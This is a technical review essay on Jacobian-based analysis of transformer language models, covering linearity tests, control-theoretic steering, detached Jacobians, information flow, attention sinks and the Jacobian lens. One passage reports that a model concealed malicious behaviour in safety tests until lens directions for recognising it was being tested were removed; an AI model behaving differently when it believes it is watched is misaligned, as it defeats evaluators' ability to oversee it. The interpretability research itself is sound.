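Most of the error arises in the layers after the replaced component. The curvature of the score with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Testing a component in isolation is therefore a poor guide to how well the approximation works through the whole network. Zhang and Wang suggest dividing the quadratic term by the linear estimate and checking components where the ratio is high. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off.

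Taking the gradient halfway between a and a′ also helps, because it cancels the quadratic term. When the GELU neuron moves from 0 to 1, its output changes by 0.84. The slope at 0.5 predicts a change of 0.87, while the slope at 0 predicts 0.50. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that the midpoint estimate also came close to the true effect when whole states were replaced in language models.

### Linear control of Gemma-2-2B

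Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, used layer Jacobians to change a model's behaviour. At every layer, they add a vector to the last token's stream to push the activations towards a target such as less toxic text. They compute each vector with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control engineering method that balances deviations from the target against the size of the corrections. This method needs the full Jacobian of every layer. To avoid recomputing the Jacobians for each new token, they compute them once, at the average activations for prompts with the desired quality.

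The linear approximation at each layer is assumed to have an error of at most ½L‖δ‖², where δ is the deviation from the average activations. Later layers can amplify or shrink these errors. If each layer multiplies the accumulated error by g and adds a new error e, the total after ten layers is 10e for g = 1, about 26e for g = 1.2 and about 4.5e for g = 0.8. The controller's corrections reduce g, so the error can stay limited even if the model alone would amplify it.

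The resulting bound held at every layer in ten controlled runs of Gemma-2-2B, but this is limited evidence for the linear approximation. L was estimated at each layer as the largest value of 2‖error‖/‖δ‖² in sampled runs of the same kind, so the bound was likely to hold on similar runs even if the errors were large. The test also didn't measure how errors accumulate without the controller.

Skifstad and colleagues also compared 50 Jacobians at each layer, taken on different prompts, using a similarity score between 0 and 1 that weights each direction by its singular value. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. The score uses only the left singular vectors, the directions a layer writes to, so two Jacobians could score 1 while responding to completely different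 inputs.

Steering reduced toxic continuations from 4.16 to 0.18 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.14 to 0.12 per cent in Llama-3-8B. A simpler controller with the same targets but no Jacobians reached 0.80 and 0.66 per cent, so the Jacobians probably help. But both controllers measure the activations at every layer and correct for errors, so they can succeed with a fairly inaccurate model of the layers. Steering Gemma also had the drawback of making its text less predictable, with perplexity under a separate model rising from 8.95 to 12.26.

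### The detached Jacobian

Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* takes a different approach and computes matrices that reproduce a model's output almost perfectly at one input but are not its derivative. Many models consist of operations of the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. In RMSNorm, A(x) scales the input by 1/s, and in an attention head it contains the attention weights. Golden fixes each A(x) at its value for one prompt by excluding it from differentiation. The output is then a linear function of the input, and automatic differentiation gives a matrix for each input token, called the detached Jacobian J⁺ᵢ. The products J⁺ᵢxᵢ sum to the output.

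The two kinds of Jacobian differ in every part of a layer:

| Part | True derivative | Detached version |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, with u along x | (I − uuᵀ)/s | I/s |
| GELU at z = 1 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| GELU at z = −1 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Attention head | copying, key and query terms | copying term only |

At z = 1, GELU equals 1 × Φ(1) = 0.84, so a frozen slope of 0.84 gives the right output. If z rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.109. Using the derivative gives an estimated rise of 0.108, while using the frozen slope gives 0.084. At z = −1, the frozen slope is positive although the derivative is negative.

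The two Jacobians differ even more for a whole MLP sublayer. Apart from the effect of ε, scaling x does not change the sublayer's update, so the true update Jacobian maps x to zero. The detached Jacobian maps x to the entire update, so it reproduces the output but does not give the effect of changing the input, which requires the true Jacobian.

In 64-bit arithmetic, Golden's reconstructions for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models had relative errors below 10⁻¹³, while the true Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gives errors of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. The later version more accurately calls the mapping "pointwise" linear, since Golden states that the matrix would be extremely different a short distance away. The method also requires layers without bias vectors.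 GPT-2 has them, so its output would be the matrix product plus a constant.

The singular values of J⁺ fall off quickly. Over 100 short phrases, the mean stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, so the largest singular value accounts for nearly all of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm. The singular vectors often decode to words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the input directions in Llama 3.2 3B decoded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions to possible next words such as "most" and "first". In Qwen 3 14B, readable words appeared from about layer 25.

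Infinitely many matrices map a given x to a given y, so an exact reconstruction is not evidence for any particular one. One of them is yxᵀ/‖x‖², which has a stable rank of 1. Its input direction, x, decodes to the input token, and its output direction, y, decodes to the predicted token. Low rank and readable leading singular vectors are therefore somewhat expected, whatever the model does. The second and third singular vectors are more informative, because yxᵀ/‖x‖² has only one nonzero singular value. In Qwen 3 14B, they decoded to related words such as "coast", "highway" and "exit".

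The result also depends on which factors one freezes. In SwiGLU, Golden freezes the factor SiLU(W_gate x). Freezing W_up x and the sigmoid inside SiLU instead would reproduce the output equally well, but with a different matrix and different singular values.

Some evidence suggests that J⁺ is useful on inputs other than the one it was computed for. Golden computed it for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of other prompts, and mixed the result into a middle layer. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. These were pilot results on a few prompts, and pushing a model towards a concept takes much less precision than predicting its response to a small change.

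### Weighting directions by natural variation

A singular value measures how much the Jacobian stretches a step of length 1, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose a Jacobian stretches one direction by 10 and another by 1, and activations typically vary by 0.01 along the first and by 5 along the second. The typical effects on the output are then 0.1 and 5, so the direction with the larger singular value has an effect 50 times smaller.

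To take this into account, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the stream at the layer's input over a sample of text (in the singular value decomposition, the same letter stands for a different matrix). If a change δ has covariance Σ, its effect Jδ has covariance JΣJᵀ. The square roots of the eigenvalues of JΣJᵀ are the singular values of

J Σ^(1/2)

and they give the typical size of the response along each output direction. In the example, J is diag(10, 1) and Σ^(1/2) is diag(0.01, 5), so the product is diag(0.1, 5). There is no need to compute the matrix square root. If X holds N centred activations, one per row, the matrix JXᵀ/√N has the same nonzero singular values.

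Another advantage of JΣ^(1/2) is that its singular values do not change when a stream coordinate is measured in different units, while those of J do. However, JΣ^(1/2) weights directions by typical differences between tokens, which are often too large for the linear approximation to hold. It is therefore better suited to ranking directions than to predicting the size of an effect.

GPT-2's residual stream has outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest. A step of length 1 is tiny compared with the usual values of these coordinates but large for most others. An outlier coordinate can therefore have a small singular gain and still account for much of the actual variation in a layer's output.

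The choice of tokens for Σ also matters a great deal, because the first token's vector in GPT-2 is extremely long. Suppose a coordinate is 3,000 at the first token of each 100-token prompt and 0 everywhere else. Including the first token gives this coordinate a standard deviation of about 300 and would make it dominate JΣ^(1/2), although it does not vary at all across the other 99 tokens. A large but constant coordinate, by contrast, adds nothing to Σ, but it raises s and so shrinks the response to every other coordinate.

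Normalisation also weakens the response to changes in outlier coordinates. If one coordinate accounts for 3,000 of a centred vector's total length of 3,600, about 69 per cent of the squared length of a unit step along that coordinate lies along u, the direction that normalisation cancels. The step therefore has only about 55 per cent of the effect of a unit step perpendicular to u. The derivative at the operating point does not capture the effect of shrinking the outlier a lot, which would reduce s and amplify all the other coordinates.

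Covariance also affects which controls are fair. In the GPT-2 experiments described above, Heimersheim found that steps towards other real activations changed the output more than steps towards random ones, even when the random activations had matching covariance. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, then introduced a better baseline, against which the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders no longer looked unusually harmful. Heimersheim concluded that baseline effects might also largely explain the earlier difference between real and random activations.

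### Testing the approximation on a given model

These results suggest a way to test the approximation for a particular sublayer, layer or stack of layers:

1. Run a prompt, record the input x and compute Jδ by automatic differentiation for each direction to be tested.
2. Choose steps from about 0.001 to 1 times the length of the centred stream vector, each about three times the last. The largest should match the distance between real activations, since a short range can miss a jump.
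3. For each step, run the sublayer or layers on x + δ and compute the relative error, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x) − Jδ‖ / ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖. Do the same for −δ, since the quadratic part of the error is the same for both and the linear part of the response changes sign.
4. Use several kinds of direction: the top singular vectors of J, random directions, random directions with the natural covariance, and differences between real activations. Test the sum of two directions as well, since a linear map must respond to it with the sum of the two responses.
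5. Repeat on many prompts and token positions, with the first token kept separate, and look at the spread of errors as well as the average.

The relative error should rise in proportion to the step size over some range. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) describes a sweep over step sizes in which the response stayed roughly proportional to the step within a limited range, and the measures of nonlinearity mostly stayed below 0.20. At very small steps, the error measure became unreliable because it divides by a tiny number.

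Rounding sets another lower limit on the step size. In 32-bit arithmetic, *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) finds that tiny successive steps in the input usually leave the output unchanged but occasionally make it jump. The median slope between steps was 0, while the mean was orders of magnitude larger. If the relative error grows as the steps shrink, the remedy is to use 64-bit arithmetic or a larger minimum step.

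## What singular values say about information flow

A layer can respond weakly to a change in the residual stream and still preserve all the information about it. Suppose a layer multiplies one coordinate by 0.001 and leaves the others alone. Multiplying that coordinate by 1,000 recovers the input exactly. The input can be recovered from the output of any invertible map, so a linear layer loses no information if none of its singular values is zero. Stretching a coordinate by 1,000 doesn't add information either. Singular values measure sensitivity, and they affect information only if something limits how precisely the next layer, or an observer, can read the output.

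### A linear layer with noise

The standard model of limited precision adds random noise to the output, y = Jx + n. Let the entries of x be independent and normally distributed with variance S, and those of n with variance N. The information that y carries about x is the entropy of y minus the entropy of n. Along the output direction uᵢ, y has variance σᵢ²S + N and the noise has variance N, and each doubling of a normal variable's variance adds half a bit to its entropy. The difference is therefore

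½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢ² S/N) bits,

where S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. Each singular direction acts as a separate channel.

| Singular value | Bits at S/N = 1 | Bits at S/N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A direction with a singular value of 10 carries more than 400 times as much information as one with a singular value of 0.1 when the signal-to-noise ratio is 1, but only about three times as much when the ratio is 10,000.

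The noise level can change which of two layers passes on more information. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a layer with singular values 10 and 0.1 carries 3.3 bits, and a layer with singular values 2 and 2 carries 2.3. At a ratio of 10,000 the order reverses, with 13.3 bits for the first layer and 15.3 for the second. The spectral norm can also be a badly misleading measure of information flow. A layer whose only nonzero singular value is 10 has the same Frobenius norm as a layer with a hundred singular values of 1, and ten times the spectral norm, but at a ratio of 1 it carries 3.3 bits and the other layer carries 50.

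The formula assumes that the input varies equally in all directions. If it doesn't, one can replace S with 1 and use the singular values of JΣ^(1/2), which weight each direction by how much the input varies along it.

Amplification can protect information from later noise, but it can't restore information lost to earlier noise. Suppose the stream already contains a signal and noise of equal variance along one direction, which allows 0.5 bits. A layer that stretches this direction tenfold stretches both, so the information stays at 0.5 bits. If a later step adds more noise of the original size, 0.496 bits remain, compared with 0.29 if the layer had left the direction unstretched.

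### Possible sources of noise

GPT-2 has no random step between the prompt and the predicted probabilities, so the noise in the formula must represent something else, and rounding error is the most literal candidate. If a coordinate varies by about 1 and 32-bit arithmetic adds errors of about 10⁻⁷, a singular value of 1 allows about 23 bits and a singular value of 0.1 about 20, so shrinking a direction tenfold loses only about 3 bits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adjacent numbers are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2 and 16 apart near 3,000, so rounding can erase a small update to a very large coordinate.

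Rounding does destroy information in a case studied in *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024), which compares a prompt with the same prompt after its last token is repeated. The paper proves that the two final states at the last token become arbitrarily close as the prompt grows, provided that the effect of position fades with distance. This happens because attention averages. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 500 tokens, one extra token moves the average by about 0.002 of the distance between that token's vector and the others, and bfloat16 will usually round away a change of 0.002 in a number near 1.

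They then measured the effect in Google's Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a sequence. Adding a single 1 to about 50 identical digits changed the final state by an amount close to machine precision. When the digits varied, the states became this close only in longer sequences. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart. The two states would still differ in exact arithmetic, so the loss depends on rounding, not on a small derivative alone.

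Interference between features is probably a larger source of noise in practice. A neuron reads the residual stream along one direction, and many features contribute to the value it reads. If the neuron responds to one of these features, the others act as noise. This noise can be as large as the signal and differs between neurons, so a layer has no single signal-to-noise ratio.

The model introduces real randomness when it samples a token. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and a change in the stream raises the difference between their scores (logits) by 0.1. One sampled token gives only about 0.002 bits of evidence about whether the change occurred, although you could determine this exactly from the probabilities.

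These interpretations of the noise give very different bit counts for the same Jacobian, so a bit count is meaningful only for a given noise level and reader.

### Zero singular values and deletion

The noise level is irrelevant only when a singular value is zero, because the output then does not respond to changes in that direction at all. If the zero singular value belongs to an update Jacobian, the skip connection still carries the direction forward, so the information in it is not deleted. For example, if the update Jacobian of a GPT-2 small sublayer has rank 10, it has 758 zero singular values, and the full Jacobian passes every change in those 758 dimensions unchanged.

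A layer can delete information only if its full Jacobian, I + J, has a singular value near zero, and even a nearly complete deletion may leave much of it. If the update cancels 90 per cent of the signal along a direction, the singular value of I + J is 0.1, and at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000 half of the original 6.6 bits remain.

GPT-2 loses directions completely in one place, the normalisation before the final prediction. This normalisation has no skip connection, so the two directions it cancels have no effect on the output to first order.

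A singular value of exactly zero also describes a layer only near one input. The function x³ has a derivative of zero at x = 0, but it is invertible, so its output always determines its input. The function x² has a nonzero derivative at both 1 and −1, but it maps both to 1, so the sign is lost. The Jacobian at one operating point does not show whether a layer merges two distinct inputs, because that depends on the layer's behaviour over the whole range between them.

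If the update f never changes by more than a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the change in its input, then x + f(x) is invertible and no information is lost. One can recover x from the output y by starting with any guess and repeatedly replacing it with y − f(guess), which converges to x. The condition has to hold for every possible input, so norms below 1 on a few prompts, like those Garcia reports for the later layers of GPT-2 medium, don't establish it.

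The effective rank of a whole stack also needs careful interpretation. Fernando and Guitchounts found a value of 6.7 for the product of Llama's 32 layer Jacobians. In a simpler example with the same 4,096 dimensions, 7 singular values are 100 and the other 4,089 are 1, so the entropy formula gives an effective rank of about 12. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the 7 strong directions carry about 47 bits in total and the weak ones about 2,040. A low effective rank therefore means that a few directions receive most of the amplification, but almost all the information could still pass through the others.

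### Sensitivity of the last token to the prompt

The next-token prediction depends on the final state of the last token. For each prompt token, one d × d block of the cumulative Jacobian describes how strongly that final state responds to the token's starting vector.

This approach comes from graph neural networks, in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its vector using the vectors of its neighbours. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, gives the example of a graph in which every node has k neighbours. After l layers, a node's fixed-size vector has to summarise about kˡ other nodes. Researchers call the resulting loss of distant signals over-squashing. They usually measure it with the Jacobian of one node's late state with respect to another node's input, which they bound using a power of the matrix that records which nodes are connected. Lee describes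 the Jacobian as the most faithful measure of over-squashing, but adds that researchers almost never use the bounds because they take too much computation at scale, and use simpler properties of the graph instead. The Jacobian measures sensitivity, so a weak response does not by itself show that information has been lost.

Barbero and colleagues applied the idea to transformers that read text from left to right. Let Λ_ℓ be the matrix of attention weights in layer ℓ. Their theorem bounds the norm of the last token's response to token i by

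C · [(Λ_L/β + I) ⋯ (Λ₁/β + I)]ₙᵢ

where β is a constant that represents layer normalisation and C combines the remaining scale factors and the MLPs' Lipschitz constants. Multiplying out the product gives one term per route. At each layer, a route either stays at the same token through the skip connection or moves to a later token, at the cost of the corresponding attention weight.

With three tokens, attention spread evenly over all visible tokens and β = 1, the last token accounts for two thirds of the bound after one layer, and the first two tokens for a sixth each. After 12 layers, the first token accounts for 94 per cent, the second for 5 per cent and the last for less than 1 per cent. The first token's share grows because later tokens can attend to it and pass its content on by many routes, whereas the last token's own content can only stay at its position through every layer.

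Barbero and colleagues also prove that, with identical attention in every layer and suitable scale factors, the bound for every token except the first falls to zero as the number of layers grows. They conclude that in this limit the output depends only on the first token, with a derivative of exactly 1. But the bound only limits the size of this derivative to at most 1, and the true value could be much smaller.

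The theorem makes two simplifications that limit what it implies for real models. It treats the attention weights as fixed, which leaves out the key and query terms, so it can't account for a change that redirects attention. It also treats normalisation as the same constant for every token. In GPT-2 medium, heads respond much less to a change in the first token than to a change in other tokens, because the first token's vector is so long. The bound is therefore least reliable for the first token, which is the one it favours most.

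Behavioural tests with Gemini 1.5 fit the theory. Barbero and colleagues asked it for the last element of a sequence of ones ending in a zero, and for the first element of a sequence starting with a zero. The second task seemed considerably easier. On the first, Gemini began to answer "one" incorrectly when the sequence length reached about 300. Warning it that the answer was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, as did using alternating ones and zeros. These tests don't measure a Jacobian, and a model that had learned to expect repetition would probably make the same mistake. That the warning helped also suggests that the zero had often reached the final state in some form.

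### Attention sinks

A follow-up by Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, treats high sensitivity as the danger. If a change to one token spreads to all the others, repeated mixing can make their vectors too similar to be useful. The first paper treats a low Jacobian norm as a sign of a problem, while the second treats it as protection against this mixing, so neither large nor small values are good in themselves.

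The new bound covers several attention heads. A route takes one step per layer, and each step is weighted by the sum of the attention weights that all the heads give it. The total over routes is then multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with depth. The bound ignores layer normalisation and again treats the attention weights as fixed. More layers, heads and tokens mean more routes, so larger models should need stronger protection.

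The proposed protection is an attention sink, usually the first token. If a head gives 80 per cent of its weight to the first token, the other tokens get the remaining 20 per cent. A route that moves between ordinary tokens in two successive layers has a weight of at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per pair of such heads. The sink's content adds little, because its value vector can be very short. In one Gemma 7B head that responds to apostrophes, the beginning-of-sequence token had the shortest value vector, so attending to it left the residual stream almost unchanged.

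To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a short biography of Shakespeare and recorded how far the change spread through Gemma 7B's layers. It spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the text. Part of that extra spread could come from running the model on input it can't handle. When they trained models of about 120 million parameters with the marker always first, leaving it out raised the loss on new text from 2.69 to 7.56. Replacing a word is also a much larger change than the infinitesimal ones a Jacobian describes, and the test used only one text.

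The comparison between models is more persuasive. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.8 was 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion. In small models trained on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths, sinks hardly appeared at 128 tokens and became common at longer lengths. Both trends agree with the bound, but they would also agree with any other explanation in which large models have more heads with no useful function on a given token.

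### Lyapunov exponents for pairs of tokens

Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ODE Transformers*, built a transformer whose weights vary smoothly with depth, so that the stream follows a differential equation. It predicts text about as well as ordinary models of the same size. They wanted to know how strongly each earlier token affects the next prediction, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens with d = 768 has a state of 768,000 numbers, and they considered its full set of Lyapunov exponents infeasible to compute. They therefore followed one pair of tokens at a time with

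dYᵢⱼ/dt = Jᵢⱼ Yᵢⱼ, with Yᵢⱼ = I at the start,

where t is depth and Jᵢⱼ is the response of token j's rate of change to token i. A Lyapunov exponent then summarises the growth of Yᵢⱼ.

The Jacobian in this equation includes the key term, so it reflects how a token attracts attention as well as how much weight it has. This improves on attention maps and on the bounds above. The results are coloured word maps for five texts. In an article about the band BIGBANG, where the next word is "its", the band's name has a high exponent. In a news report about the game of Go, where the next word is "match", the word "match" in "five-match" stands out. Tong and colleagues concede that the method may overestimate the word "mammalian" in a text about sleep. The evidence is weak because the examples are hand-picked and there is no numerical test.

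A more basic problem is that the equation, as written, leaves out all routes through other tokens. Suppose token 3 reads only token 2, and token 2 reads only token 1. The Jacobian between tokens 1 and 3 is zero at every depth, so Y stays equal to the identity and the exponent is 0. Token 3's true response to token 1 starts at zero and becomes positive through token 2. A token with no connection to token 3 would also have an exponent of 0. The correct equation sums over all intermediate tokens and starts from zero when the two tokens are different.

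For the last token alone, computing the full response in GPT-2 small takes only 768 backward passes, as many as for a single attention sublayer. The result includes all the routes, the key and query terms, and the actual normalisation.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens averages such responses to read the stream's contents. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) take the derivative of the final state at token t′ with respect to the state at layer ℓ and token t. They average it over all t, all t′ from t onwards and 1,000 prompts, which gives one d × d matrix J_ℓ per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding, the matrix that turns the final state into a score for each vocabulary token. They then rank the tokens by score. Setting J_ℓ to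 the identity gives the older logit lens, which reads a middle layer as though it were the last.

Golden's singular vectors also decode to words, but they come from a matrix built for one prompt. The averaged Jacobian is meant to capture what an activation generally makes the model likely to say, now or later. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "thoughts" and "consciousness". It also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they become predictions of the next token.

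Each vocabulary token has its own lens vector, a row of the unembedding matrix times J_ℓ. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so together they can describe any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of combinations of a few lens vectors with positive weights. To test its role, they swapped an activation's components along two lens vectors while leaving the rest unchanged, and in other experiments they removed the J-space component. After the removal, the model still produced fluent text and parsed its input, but it performed poorly on more complex internal reasoning.

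In some safety tests, removing the lens vectors that reflected the model's recognition of being tested (such as "fake" and "fictional") exposed malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations too, and removing the corresponding lens directions largely reversed the improvement.

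Such interventions are better evidence than a large singular value that a direction carries information the model uses, because they show what happens when the direction is changed. They don't show that the lens finds all such information. The lens covers only concepts that fit into one vocabulary token, and Gurnee and colleagues call it an approximate and incomplete picture of the underlying structure.

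### Directions that survive averaging

Ostrow and colleagues identified three factors that depend on direction: average gain, lag coherence and context coherence. The top singular value of the lens is the largest product of these factors over all directions.

Suppose every individual Jacobian has two singular values, both equal to s. The first direction always has the same effect. The second direction's effect flips sign from one later token to the next and, at random, from one prompt to another. Averaging the Jacobians to form the lens keeps the first singular value at s but reduces the second to zero. The lens therefore detects only the first direction, even though both carry the same amount of information in any single context, given equal signal and noise. The lens is also the same whether the first direction accounts for almost none of the activation variance or almost all of it. Ostrow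 and colleagues use this example to prove that the lens's singular values do not determine how much variance its directions explain. This fits the finding of Gurnee and colleagues that the J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the activation variance.

In that example, the average has fewer active directions than any individual matrix, but in the flat-spectrum construction described earlier it has more. To compare the average with the individual matrices in real models, Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 exact Jacobians in each of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. Each Jacobian measures how the last layer at one token responds to changes in the middle layer at the token before. They used 96 short texts, ranging from Wikipedia articles in six languages to recipes and contracts. In all four models, the spectrum of the average differed visibly from those of the individual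 Jacobians.

Averaging over a finite number of prompts also does not cancel random effects completely. If a direction has an effect of fixed size but random orientation in each of 1,000 independent prompts, its gain in the averaged Jacobian is typically about 3 per cent of its gain on a single prompt. Small singular values of the lens may therefore reflect only the number of prompts.

Averaging over later tokens favours slowly changing information, such as the topic of a text, over word-by-word information such as syntax. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that multiply the response at a distance of τ tokens by a wave, e^(−iωτ), before averaging. Setting the frequency ω to zero gives the ordinary lens, and higher frequencies pick out effects that alternate from token to token.

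The artificial task used to test the theory required the model to track several hidden states, each moving around a ring. In one experiment, the states differed only in how long they persisted, and in another only in how fast they rotated. The theory predicted the order of the states in the lens and the persistence at which two of them would swap places, the latter with an error of up to about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody has tested whether the three factors predict the order of the lens's directions in a full-sized language model.

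### The lens on GPT-2

A blogger's replication on GPT-2 was much less favourable to the Jacobian lens. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top predicted token, taking the median over 60 new prompts. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers. The exception was the first layer, where the reported ranks were 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, which is practically a tie and, as printed, a narrow loss for the Jacobian lens.

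The Jacobian lens should be better suited to predicting tokens further ahead, but in the small model it was also worse there, by 8 to 9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) at each of the next five tokens. In the medium model the gap was 5 nats for the nearest token and 7.3 for the furthest. Every gap was smaller in the medium model than in the small one, although the replication describes the gap as widening with model size. The difference between the gaps for near and distant tokens was larger in the medium model.

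The code seems to be sound. Replacing the averaged matrix with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives passed a finite-difference check. Increasing the sample from 30 to 150 text sequences barely changed the results. Omitting the first 16 tokens of each text improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and omitting 32 improved it to 408. Positions near the start, where GPT-2's vectors are abnormally long, evidently distort the average. Even with these tokens omitted, the logit lens performed better at every layer.

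A lens can also rank well for the wrong reason. When the replication kept only the largest 1 per cent of the matrix entries, the Jacobian lens won on rank at 7 of 11 layers. But its top tokens were commas, spaces and other filler, with only nine different ones across the 60 prompts. The entries it kept came from GPT-2's outlier dimensions.

The test is limited because it measures recovery of the next token, which the logit lens does best, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues designed their lens to find words the model might output later, and many of their examples are not the next token. Their main results come from far larger models and use an average over 1,000 prompts. The replication included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the lens directions affect GPT-2's computation.

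How the lens uses the Jacobian could also explain part of the failure. A derivative predicts the effect of a change in the activation, but the lens multiplies the whole activation by J_ℓ. Predicting the final state would also require a constant term, which the lens lacks. That term could be large in GPT-2, where a few coordinates have very large and nearly constant values. A simple test would be to subtract the mean activation before applying J_ℓ and add the mean final state afterwards.
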